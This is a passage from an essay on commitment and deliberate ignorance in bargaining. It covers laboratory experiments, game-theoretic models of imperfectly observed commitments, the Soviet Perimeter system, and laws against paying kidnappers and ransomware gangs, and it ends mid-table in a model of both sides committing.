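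First players also became less greedy with practice. At a probability of 0.9, their demands fell by about 0.11 units a round, or 6 to 7 units over the session. The share of first players who typically asked for half at every probability rose from 20 per cent in the first 20 rounds to 43 per cent in the last 20. Fischer and colleagues think first players learned from rejections to play fair. If so, choosing not to see the other's demand helps most against an opponent who has not yet learned that people reject greedy demands.

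### Do people punish deliberate ignorance?

In Copenhagen, players who saw the other refuse to look hardly ever took offence and wrecked the deal. After a visible refusal, A asked for more than 50 in only 5 of 382 encounters. But refusing to look brought B no more than an equal share, so A had little to resent. People may be less forgiving when someone refuses to look in order to get more than half.

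*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) tested this with 592 participants at the University of Cologne, each of whom played once. Proposers could remain ignorant of a different fact, which was how much an offer was worth to the responder. They chose between an option that paid them €6 and one that paid them €4. In half of the games the players' interests conflicted, because the responder got €1 from the €6 option and €5 from the €4 option. In the other half the €6 option was better for both. The responder always knew which case applied and could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

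Some proposers could not choose whether to be informed. When they knew that their interests conflicted with the responder's, 9 of 16 chose the €6 option, and 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. When they could not find out whether their interests conflicted, 15 of 16 chose the €6 option, and 15 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. Over both cases, uninformed proposers earned €5.69 on average and informed ones €5.19. These results support Schelling's claim that an uninformed bargainer can have the advantage, at least when the bargainer has no choice about being uninformed.

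In another version, the proposer could find out for free, and the responder learned whether he had done so. Of 95 proposers, 23 chose not to know, and all 23 picked the €6 option. In the conflict case, 7 of 12 responders accepted it from a proposer who had chosen not to know, compared with 14 of 35 who accepted it from a proposer who had found out. The difference is not statistically significant with so few people. Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked those 35 responders what they would have done if the proposer had remained ignorant, and 21 said they would have accepted, significantly more than the 14 who had.

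Responders thus seem to resent deliberate ignorance more than unavoidable ignorance, but less than a knowingly greedy offer. In the conflict case, a proposer who finds out can safely earn €4, because every responder accepted the €4 option there. An ignorant proposer who chooses the €6 option does better on average only if more than two-thirds of responders accept it. When the ignorance was deliberate, 58 per cent accepted, which is not quite enough, compared with 94 per cent when it was unavoidable.

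Conrads and Irlenbusch then made deliberate ignorance harder to detect by having attempts to find out fail half of the time. A responder who faced an ignorant proposer could not tell whether the proposer had tried. In the conflict case, 21 of 31 responders (68 per cent) accepted the €6 option, just over the break-even point. Ignorant proposers averaged €5.20 and those who had found out averaged €4.83, a significant difference. But the ignorant group includes proposers who had tried to find out and failed, and people who choose ignorance are not typical. Of the 23 deliberately ignorant proposers, 12 said they would have chosen the €6 option in the conflict case even if they had known, whereas only 3 of the 35 who did find out chose it.

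These results qualify Schelling's remark that becoming unreachable works even when the other side can see the motive. Unlike the man with the cut telephone line, a proposer in Cologne needed the responder to accept his offer, so the responder's opinion of him mattered. When a bargainer will need the other side's goodwill after closing a channel, it helps to have another plausible reason for closing it, such as a flight or a broken phone.

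### Uninformed bargainers who do worse

Some experiments have found that being uninformed can hurt a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite 1982 work by Roth and Murnighan, in which negotiators offered less when they knew their opponent was unaware of how much there was to divide. They also cite a 1996 study by Kagel, Kim and Moser as similar evidence.

The difference probably lies in what the bargainer did not know. B in Copenhagen had not seen A's demand, but he knew that there were 100 points, so he could ask for 50, and A could predict that he would. Not seeing the demand helped B because he could not give in to it. A bargainer who does not know the total, however, cannot tell whether an offer of 40 is half of 80 or a fifth of 200, and his inability to recognize a bad offer helps only his opponent. He should therefore find out as much as he can about what is at stake before he stops listening.

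A 1960 experiment by Siegel and Fouraker fits this explanation. A buyer and a seller bargained over price and quantity. The buyer knew both sides' profits, while the seller knew only his own. The less informed side tended to do better, although not significantly so. Siegel and Fouraker thought that a seller who did not know how much the buyer could concede set himself a higher target and made concessions more slowly. He still knew what each deal was worth to him, so he could turn down a bad one.

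Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each person choose whether to learn, for free, which one they were about to play. The other player learned of this choice before the game began. The players' interests coincided in both games, conflicted in both, or coincided in one and conflicted in the other. They report that participants understood that declining the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and tended to decline it when a rational player would.

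This supports the general idea, although the participants did not know which game they were in, whereas B did not know what A had demanded. None of these later experiments repeats the Copenhagen design, so the estimates of how slowly people learn to refuse, and of how likely it must be that the refusal is noticed, still depend on one set of sessions from 2006.

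## Commitments that are hidden or poorly observed

In the Copenhagen experiment, refusing to look at the other player's demand backfired when the other player did not know about the refusal. A price ceiling or a threat also works only if the other side knows about it. In practice, the other side often has good but imperfect evidence, such as a rumour or a spy's report. Results in game theory are surprisingly divided on whether a commitment that the other side can detect with 99 per cent accuracy is worth nearly as much as one in plain view.

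### Bagwell's two firms

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees exactly what he did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and relaxed the second. In his example, two firms sell the same product. The leader decides whether to produce a large or a normal amount, and the follower then produces a small or a normal amount. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives these payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair:

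| | Follower produces a small amount | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a large amount | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader produces the normal amount, because it earns him 1 more than a large amount whatever the follower does. Her best reply is also the normal amount, and each gets 4. If she sees his output before she chooses, he produces a large amount. She then cuts back, because that earns her 2 instead of 1, and he gets 5, which is 1 more than when they choose at the same time.

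Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in a hundred, and that both players use pure strategies, meaning that neither chooses at random. The leader can't always produce a large amount in equilibrium. The follower would expect him to, so she would assume that any report of normal output was an error and cut back anyway. But if she cuts back whatever she reads, he would rather produce the normal amount and get 6.

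If she instead expects normal output, she dismisses any report of large output and produces the normal amount. He then has no reason to produce more, since he would get 3 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and in it the leader loses his advantage. The argument doesn't depend on the error rate, so it applies even to a report that is wrong one time in a million. It fails only if the report is never wrong, because the follower then has no grounds for dismissing it.

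A small cost of observing the leader's move has much the same effect. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, describe a 2004 model by Vardy in which the follower sees the leader's move only if she pays. A follower who is sure what the leader will do won't pay even a small amount to look, and a leader who knows the follower isn't looking has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this result to many standard models of competition, although the advantage of committing returns if the players are not fully rational.

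### How much does the leader really lose?

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomize. His example has such an equilibrium, and it is nearly as good for the leader as perfect observation. When the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the leader in this equilibrium produces a large amount 99 per cent of the time. The follower always cuts back when the report is "large" and does so 49 per cent of the time when it is "normal".

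To see why the follower is willing to randomize, imagine 10,000 leaders who behave this way. She receives a false report of "normal" about 99 of the 9,900 who produce a large amount, and a true one about 99 of the 100 who produce the normal amount. A report of "normal" is therefore equally likely to be true or false, and the two possible mistakes would reduce her payoff by the same amount. With this error rate of 1 per cent, the leader gets 4.99 on average, compared with 5 under perfect observation. He still gets 4.88 if the error rate is 10 per cent and 4.5 if it is 25 per cent. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium disappears just above 25 per cent.

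*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with any number of players. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the perfectly observed game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small observation errors.

But Bagwell's pure equilibrium still exists, and a third equilibrium gives the leader only 4.01. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked which of these equilibria players would reach if they gradually switched to strategies that did better. Only one of the learning processes they studied always preserved the leader's advantage. The rest could end in the pure equilibrium, and typically did. Anyone who departs from that equilibrium does worse, whereas players who are randomizing are indifferent between their options,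 so they have little incentive to return if they drift away.

A leader keeps his advantage by occasionally failing to use it, because his lapses give the follower a reason to read the report. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers nearly always have such a reason, since people are seldom completely certain what someone else will do. With Bagwell's payoffs, very little doubt is enough. Suppose the follower thinks that slightly more than one leader in a hundred produces the normal amount out of caution, confusion or lack of capacity. If reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a report of "normal" is then more likely to be true than false, so she acts on it. A leader who is free to choose gets 4.98 from a large output and 4.02 from a normal one, so he commits to the large output without needing to randomize.

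Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a follower who either sees the leader's move correctly or does not see it at all. The leader knows only the probability that she sees it. In their example, he gets 7 if he commits and she gives way, and 4 if he commits and she does not. If he holds back, he gets 10 if she gives way and 6 if she does not. When the probability is at least 3/4, he commits, and even a follower who saw nothing gives way because she can work out what he did. When it is 2/3 or less, he holds back. A follower who has secretly shut her inbound channel therefore gains nothing if the leader is fairly sure that she is listening. She gets 2, the same as if she had looked, instead of the 6 she would get if he held back.

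### Do people trust an imperfect report?

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game very similar to Bagwell's. A leader who committed earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave way and 1.60 if she did not. A leader who did not commit earned 6.40 if she gave way and 3.20 if she did not. In the versions where followers could be shown the wrong choice, leaders put their choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong choice on the outside. Followers had to respond before opening the envelope.

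| Error rate | Number of leaders | Committed in the first round | Committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 per cent, five rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10 per cent, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

With a 10 per cent error rate, most leaders did not commit at first, in line with Bagwell's result. With practice, most committed, because followers usually treated the report as accurate. Across the sessions with errors, followers who received a report of commitment refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases. In the five-round session with a 10 per cent error rate, leaders earned an average of 4.55 marks a round when they committed and 3.79 when they did not. Leaders whose choices followers could see perfectly did not become more likely to commit, which Huck and Müller attributed to boredom.

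The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, published in 2000, also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. However, the leaders had only two options, and Huck and Müller suspect that leaders with more options might keep less of their advantage. The errors in what followers observed were also random, and everyone knew the error rate, whereas a bargainer who can fake evidence of a commitment gives the other side a better reason to ignore that evidence.

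When the follower sees a commitment imperfectly, it is also risky for the leader to leave her only just willing to comply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a game in which the leader commits to choosing his first action with probability *p*. His payoff is 3 + *p* if *p* is below one half, but above that the follower changes her reply and he gets only 1 + *p*. If she breaks ties in his favour, his best commitment is exactly one half, which gives him 3.5. But if she thinks that *p* is even slightly higher, he gets 1.5. Choosing 0.45 lowers his payoff by only 0.05 and gives him a margin for error. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) contains one game in which limited observation eliminates the leader's advantage and another in which it can only help him.

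The house buyer's $16,000 ceiling has a similar weakness. It leaves the seller with no gain from the sale, so even a small misunderstanding may make her refuse.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a less extreme version of the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Much of the public evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, which the journalist David Hoffman used in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In his account, the system went on duty in 1985, and the leaders could activate it during a crisis. If a crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with them and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew could launch command rockets that would radio orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter was semi-automatic because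 people still took the last step. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Perimeter could not deter an attack while it was secret. Suppose an American president in 1986 had believed that destroying Moscow would paralyse the Soviet forces. He would have had no reason to hold back because of a system he had never heard of, and that system might then have destroyed his own country. He did not have even the unreliable report that Bagwell considers. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz that people regard automated military systems as commitment devices, but people have to know that a system exists to regard it that way.

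Nicholas Thompson reported another explanation in *Wired* in 2009. Some people familiar with the system said that Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of pressure to launch early. A leader warned of an attack may have only minutes to decide, and if he waits and the warning is true, he may lose the chance to retaliate.

Invented figures show how Perimeter could change a Soviet leader's decision about whether to launch on a warning of attack. Suppose he counts launching on a false alarm as a loss of 100, and failing to retaliate against a real attack as a loss of 50. He then launches if he thinks the warning is more than two-thirds likely to be true. If Perimeter makes retaliation 90 per cent certain even after his death, the expected loss from waiting out a real attack falls from 50 to 5, and he launches only if he is more than 95 per cent sure. Perimeter has this effect on his decision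 whether or not the Americans know about the system.

The explanation gives a reason for building Perimeter, but not for hiding it. If the Soviet government had told the Americans about it, it would have gained a deterrent without putting its leaders under any more pressure to launch early. Fear of sabotage might justify hiding how the system worked, but not hiding that it existed. The explanation also reflects well on the people who built Perimeter, and nobody can check whether the system would have restrained a leader in a real crisis.

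Sawada and colleagues suggest that a government could automate its signals while still deciding for itself whether to fight. Before knowing how much it will care about a future dispute, it would commit to a rule linking its willingness to fight to some visible, costly action. The cost can be small, because the rule gives the action its meaning. A government that expects to be willing to fight in most disputes could adopt a rule under which it takes the action only when it is unwilling, so that doing nothing signals willingness. But the rule has to be public, since an adversary who doesn't know it learns nothing from the government's inaction.

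### Keeping quiet until the commitment is ready

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet premier switched on his doomsday machine before announcing it, which he planned to do the following Monday. Waiting to announce a commitment can make sense while it is unfinished, but that reason no longer applied once the machine was on.

An unfinished commitment gives the other side a reason and an opportunity to act first. If the supplier in the earlier example learns on Monday that the factory's board will adopt a price ceiling on Friday, it can pledge before Friday to stop deliveries. Suppose the two firms are dividing 100 points and whoever commits first gets 80. If the factory announces its plan and remains reachable, it gets 20. If it keeps the plan secret and there is a chance *q* that the supplier finds out in time, it expects 80 − 60*q*. Secrecy is better than giving up the plan and settling for 50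 if *q* is below one half.

A leak does much less harm if the manager is visibly unreachable until Friday, so he should publicize his absence and keep quiet about the meeting.

Secrecy also protects the means of commitment. If the seller in Schelling's house sale learns who will take the buyer's bet before the two bettors sign, she can try to prevent the bet.

A commitment that is too weak to be convincing can be worse than none. Sawada and colleagues compare two ways for a state to show that it will defend something. The state can spend money on visible preparations or stake its reputation on not backing down. If backing down would damage its reputation too little to prevent bluffing, a challenger sometimes tests the state and finds that it was willing to fight. In their model, such a weak commitment leads to more wars than spending money does.

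A bargainer who announces a limit also reveals what he would accept. Suppose the house buyer thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $16,000 or $18,000. The house is still worth $20,000 to him. If he announces a binding ceiling of $16,000, he gets the house half of the time and gains $2,000 on average. If he announces $18,000, he always gets the house, but the seller has no reason to take less than $18,000, so he again gains $2,000. Now suppose he commits to the $18,000 ceiling without telling her, and a seller with the lower minimum would settle for $17,000. He gains $3,000 or $2,000, depending on her minimum, for an average of $2,500.

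But if the ceiling is hidden, the seller can still commit herself to $19,000, and the sale would then fail. The buyer should therefore reveal the ceiling as soon as the seller seems likely to make that commitment, unless they can arrange to disclose their limits together before then.

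## Laws that stop victims from negotiating with kidnappers and ransomware gangs

Few families prepare for a kidnapping, so by the time they know they need to bind themselves, the kidnapper already has a hostage and can reach them with a demand. A law can bind everyone publicly and in advance. One example is Schelling's idea, in a footnote to his 1956 essay, of confining a hostage's friends and relatives. A kidnapper who could not reach any of them could not expect a ransom. The law would deter kidnappers only if it were in force, and they knew about it, before they chose a victim.

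To deter kidnappers, such a law would also have to stop most payments. Suppose a kidnapper values his costs and the risk of prison at $200,000, and a family would pay $1 million. Kidnapping is then worthwhile if he has more than a one in five chance of being paid. A law that stopped 70 per cent of payments would not deter him, yet it would leave most of his victims' families unable to pay a ransom. Real kidnappers differ in their costs, so a law that stopped only some payments might still deter some of them.

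The rules that governments have adopted for kidnappings leave the relatives at liberty. They restrict what the family, or the state, can hand over.

### Freezing the family's money in Italy

In March 1991, after two decades of kidnappings by mafia groups and Sardinian bandits, Italy passed a law that freezes the assets of the victim and the immediate family. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) explain in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* that the authorities could already do this at their discretion, but the new law made the freeze mandatory and restricted insurance against kidnapping. A kidnapper who could once hope that the authorities would hold off could now know, before he took anyone, that they would not. Kidnappers can still send the family demands under this law, but the relatives have less to pay with.

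Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the decline came before the 1991 law, which can at most have contributed to the last part of it. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 kidnappings across Italy between 1968 and 2012. The average fell from about 46 a year in 1974–1984 to about 10 a year in 1985–1994, and kidnappings became rare after that.

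Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze and the growing attraction of the drugs trade as parts of the explanation, but they give more weight to electoral politics, which made the safety of hostages a test of the government, and to the conduct of the police. Some kidnappings also had motives other than money, which freezing the victims' assets does not address. A gang might hold a businessman briefly because he had refused to work with it, or a landowner because he would not sell.

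The most direct evidence on the freeze concerns how long kidnappings last. Detotto and colleagues collected data on 134 victims of completed kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, all of whom survived. Their captors held them for just under two months on average, and in one case for 325 days. Using a survival model, a statistical method for analysing durations, they found that kidnappings were significantly shorter after the law. The chance of arrest, which they estimated from the outcome of the previous five cases, made no significant difference.

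In their theoretical model, the family's offer grows each day as relatives raise money and become more desperate. The kidnapper weighs a larger ransom against the chance of losing everything because the police catch him or the hostage escapes or dies. As an invented example, suppose this chance is 2 per cent a day, and the offer starts at €200,000 and rises by €10,000 a day. Leaving aside his other costs, he does best to wait 29 days, when the offer reaches €490,000. If a freeze halves the daily increase, he settles for €245,000 after 9 days. But if it halves only the starting offer, he waits 39 days, because he has less to lose by holding out. The Sardinian result suggests that the freeze worked mainly by making it harder for families to keep raising their offers.

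The freeze may have led to more deaths, but this study could not detect that because Detotto and colleagues left out 28 victims who died. They excluded these cases because they could not tell how long the kidnappings would otherwise have lasted. Kidnappers who expected a freeze may also have picked families that could find cash quickly.

Rich families were still at risk under the freeze. Kidnappers took Giuseppe Soffiantini, a textile manufacturer from the Brescia area, while it was in force. According to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*, his business had a turnover of $50 million a year, and his case revived the public argument about the law. His captors presumably expected someone to find the money. Relatives can borrow from friends or use funds that the authorities have missed, and they have good reason to keep quiet about it.

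Specialists disagree about how much such laws achieve. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings, though it may have unintended effects on how long they last and how many hostages die. Brian Jenkins, a RAND Corporation researcher who has also advised on ransom negotiations, is more sceptical. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), he writes that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time with little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may lead families to negotiate in secret and make criminals of people who are trying to save a relative. Prosecutors would struggle to bring such cases, and a kidnapper who realizes this has less reason to take the ban seriously.

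### Governments that refuse to pay terrorists

The United States announced its refusal to make concessions during a kidnapping, too late to prevent it. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September were holding two American diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. Their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he answered that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". According to Jenkins, the kidnappers heard the news and murdered both Americans and a Belgian official within hours. Nobody can know whether they would otherwise have spared the hostages. Nixon's answer could help protect only Americans who might be kidnapped later, and it became general policy.

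The policy forbids concessions, but officials have argued ever since about whether it also rules out negotiating with kidnappers or communicating with them at all. It binds only the government. Families and companies may pay, although the State Department urges them not to. Officials warned at least two families of hostages held by Islamic State that they could face prosecution if they tried to negotiate a ransom. In 2015, President Obama said that the government would not prosecute families for paying, which some newspapers wrongly reported as a change of policy. *Bringing Americans Home*, a later review of how the government treats hostage families, found that families were still confused about what they were allowed to do. In a law-review comment, Clendenin calls the policy "toothless" as long as American companies, backed by their insurers, keep meeting kidnappers' demands.

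Kidnappers are unlikely to understand the rules if American families are unsure of them. Jenkins examined a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18 of them and probably did not understand American policy. Unknown perpetrators, most of them apparently criminal gangs, carried out another 118. The gangs wanted cash and did not mind whether a government or a family paid.

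Kidnappers who do know the policy may not believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. As some hostages went free, the kidnappers took others, which gave them more people to trade. The sales became public in 1986, but those who receive a secret concession already know about it. Jenkins adds that some terrorists assume even successful rescues are disguised deals, so a government that keeps its word may still not be believed.

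A credible refusal to negotiate can also lead kidnappers to choose other victims. When the Argentine government took a hard line with urban guerrillas in the early 1970s, the guerrillas targeted companies instead. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The Argentine groups could get $1 million from one kidnapping, while the Tupamaros, guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

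### Whether refusal prevents kidnappings

Concessions can encourage kidnappers to demand more. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969. The following year it released 40 for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss one. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked for the same pattern in kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they never pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly do pay. The table gives Jenkins's figures for the percentage of cases in which kidnappers won a concession.

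| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1 | 10.7 |
| British | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| European Union, excluding Britain | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from the countries with a reputation for paying. Other governments may have made some of these concessions, and the Reagan administration made others in secret. American practice resembled the stated policy only in the later period.

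Brandt and colleagues modelled kidnappings as random events around an underlying rate and used the data to estimate when that rate changed. They estimate that kidnappers' past successes in negotiation increased kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and by 26 to 57 per cent over the whole period since 1978. They argue that the United States and Britain avoided an 87 per cent rise after 2001 by refusing to concede. An earlier study by Brandt and Sandler, which Detotto and colleagues cite, estimated that each concession led to two to three further abductions.

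Nobody can observe the kidnappings that a policy prevented, but two other studies of kidnappings that did occur found no sign that such policies protect people. *Held Hostage*, a 2015 report by Loertscher and Milton for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found little evidence that jihadist groups choose their victims by nationality. Kidnappings of French citizens had not noticeably increased, although the press often accuses France of paying ransoms. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137.

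These totals are weak evidence against deterrence because they leave out how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Suppose a country that never pays ransoms has 200,000 citizens in a dangerous region, and a country that pays has 50,000. If kidnappers take 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, the country that refuses to pay has twice as many hostages, but its citizens there are half as likely to be kidnapped.

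Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time. But Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans, so some of the increase in European hostages may have had little to do with ransoms. Jenkins calls the study's findings robust but thinks such circumstances need a closer look.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they come across and learn his nationality later, the American policy cannot protect Americans in particular. About one in five of the Western hostages was American, so if everyone else paid the same ransom, an American refusal would lower the average value of a Western hostage by about a fifth. Any deterrence would benefit all Westerners, but the American hostages would suffer the consequences if it failed.

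Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing to pay them. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with the FBI's help, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the culprits. Refusing to pay still has some use, since a ransom also funds a terrorist group's next operation. But a government can reduce kidnapping by catching the kidnappers, which does not put the burden on the hostage's family.

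The effect of American policy may become even harder to measure. Kidnappings of Americans averaged only eight a year between 1970 and 2016. The Foley Foundation, which works on behalf of Americans held abroad, counted eight hostages and 66 people in wrongful detention during 2025.

### What refusal costs the hostages

The evidence that refusal harms hostages is stronger than the evidence that it protects travellers. New America found that captors murdered 90 of the Western hostages in its database, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from the European Union, excluding Britain, went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

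Some of this difference is due to jihadists' hatred of the United States, which gave them reason to kill Americans whatever Washington's policy on ransom. But Loertscher and Milton observe that jihadists view France similarly, and French hostages were much more likely to be released. Americans also seem to be held longer. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, found that when captors wanted a ransom, they held Americans for twice as long as other hostages.

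France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues in 2010, after al-Qaeda's North African branch murdered Michel Germaneau, an aid worker whom French forces had tried to rescue. Of the 16 French deaths that New America recorded, 12 came after that rescue attempt. However, Germaneau and four others died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for actual or threatened raids, so refusing to pay was not the only cause. France also kept paying ransoms in some cases.

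A government that will not pay has to rely on diplomacy or force, and one in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage. A rescue attempt can also kill a hostage whose own side has paid. In 2014, American forces raided an al-Qaeda hideout in Yemen to free Luke Somers, an American. He died, and so did Pierre Korkie, a South African whose captors were due to release him within hours for $200,000.

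Harsher penalties for kidnapping can also endanger hostages. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) found that deaths in Italian kidnappings became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, because murder then added less to the sentence. The trend reversed when parliament increased the penalty for murder. A ban on ransoms could have a similar effect, since a kidnapper who cannot collect has less reason to keep his hostage alive.

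### Public bodies and ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into a computer network, encrypt the files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the data and threaten to publish it. In 2021, North Carolina prohibited its state agencies and local governments, including public schools and universities, from paying or communicating with such attackers. They must consult the state's information technology department instead. A narrower Florida law, adopted in 2022, prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand, but does not forbid them to talk to the gang.

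North Carolina's rule comes closer to Schelling's footnote than any of the kidnapping policies. It stops officials from replying to the gang, so they cannot haggle or ask for more time. It cannot stop them from receiving the demand, which usually arrives with the attack as a note on the victim's screen. A town in Florida can stall the gang while restoring its files from backups, or ask for proof of what the gang has stolen. But if officials keep talking, the gang may be more hopeful that they will find a way to pay, perhaps through a contractor.

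Schelling's threatener had to convince his victim that he would act against his own interest. A ransomware gang has already done the damage and loses almost nothing by withholding the key, so being unreachable does little to help a town once the gang has encrypted its files. To protect the town, a law against negotiating has to convince gangs beforehand that the town is not worth attacking.

Whether such a law deters a gang depends on how the gang chooses its targets. A gang that studies a victim's finances beforehand can easily find a published statute, but one that sends malicious emails to thousands of addresses may not know whom it has caught until it is inside the network. By then it has done most of the work, so it has little to lose by demanding a ransom. If the law stops the victim from paying, residents go without services, and people whose records the gang has copied may see them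 published, although they had no say in whether to pay.

A ban that covers only public bodies could also turn gangs towards private companies, as the Argentine government's hard line turned the guerrillas towards them. The British government's plans partly address this. In July 2025, it said it intended to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, local councils and schools. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying, so that officials could advise them and warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned gang. The plans restrict payment but leave victims free to communicate with the gangs.

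Announcing a ban before it takes effect gives gangs a reason to attack sooner if they expect payment to be harder to get later. Until the ban starts, a hospital can still pay.

It is hard to measure reliably whether these laws reduce attacks, because many victims don't disclose attacks and the number of attacks varies for unrelated reasons. A useful test would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina with attacks on similar bodies in states that have no ban. It would also have to include private companies, in case gangs had switched to them. Adding Florida, which forbids officials to pay but not to talk, could help show whether a ban on talking deters gangs more than a ban on payment alone.

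## When both sides commit: impasse in theory and at General Electric

A law against paying ransoms binds only the victim's side, and kidnappers can learn of it before they act. In wage talks or a house sale, both sides may be able to commit, and each may do so without knowing whether the other already has. If they commit to incompatible demands, the result is an impasse, as when two of Schelling's letters cross in the post. Writers on AI agents call it a commitment race when each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. Economists have modelled how often rational bargainers would reach an impasse, and the American manufacturer General Electric (GE) used similar commitment tactics on its unions for about two decades.

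### Demands that may be hard to withdraw

In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each must decide whether to stand firm or back down and accept the other's offer. Backing down does some harm, such as damaging a bargainer's reputation, but neither bargainer knows how much it would harm him until after he has made his demand. He never learns how much it would harm the other. Schelling's union officials are in a similar position when they stir up their members before wage talks.

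Suppose the two are dividing 100 points and each demands 70. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being stuck, meaning that backing down would be ruinous, and a 30 per cent chance of being able to back down without penalty. If both back down, they split the points equally. A bargainer who finds that he can back down without penalty should do so, because he will get 30 points if the other is stuck and 50 if the other also backs down, or 36 on average. Standing firm would get him 70 if the other backs down and nothing otherwise, or 21 on average. They therefore fail to agree only when both are stuck, which happens 49 per cent of the time.

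If both had demanded 90, a bargainer who was free to back down would expect 22 points from backing down and 27 from standing firm. An excessive demand can therefore fail because it leaves the other side too little reason to give in.

Crawford showed that rational bargainers may run the risk of an impasse even when both know exactly how much there is to divide.

### Why both sides try

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen simplified the problem in 2008. In their model, each side either tries to commit itself, which slightly lowers its payoff, or stays flexible. An attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the demand. An uncommitted side accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves it. If neither side is committed, they compromise, here on an even split. If both are committed to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

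Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when *q* is below 1 and trying to commit reduces a side's payoff by a small enough amount, both sides try to commit and reach an impasse with probability *q*². This is the only outcome left after repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does.

Nobody has reason to commit himself to 50 points or less, because a flexible bargainer already gets 50 from an uncommitted opponent and whatever a committed one leaves. Each side can therefore expect the other to demand more than 50 if it tries to commit. Two demands above 50 always clash, so asking for 60 instead of 90 does not make an impasse less likely. It only earns a bargainer less when his own attempt succeeds and the other's fails. Anyone who tries to commit will therefore demand practically everything.

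Suppose *q* is 0.7. The table gives the average points for each side, A's first, leaving out the small cost of trying.

| | B stays flexible | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 15, 85 |
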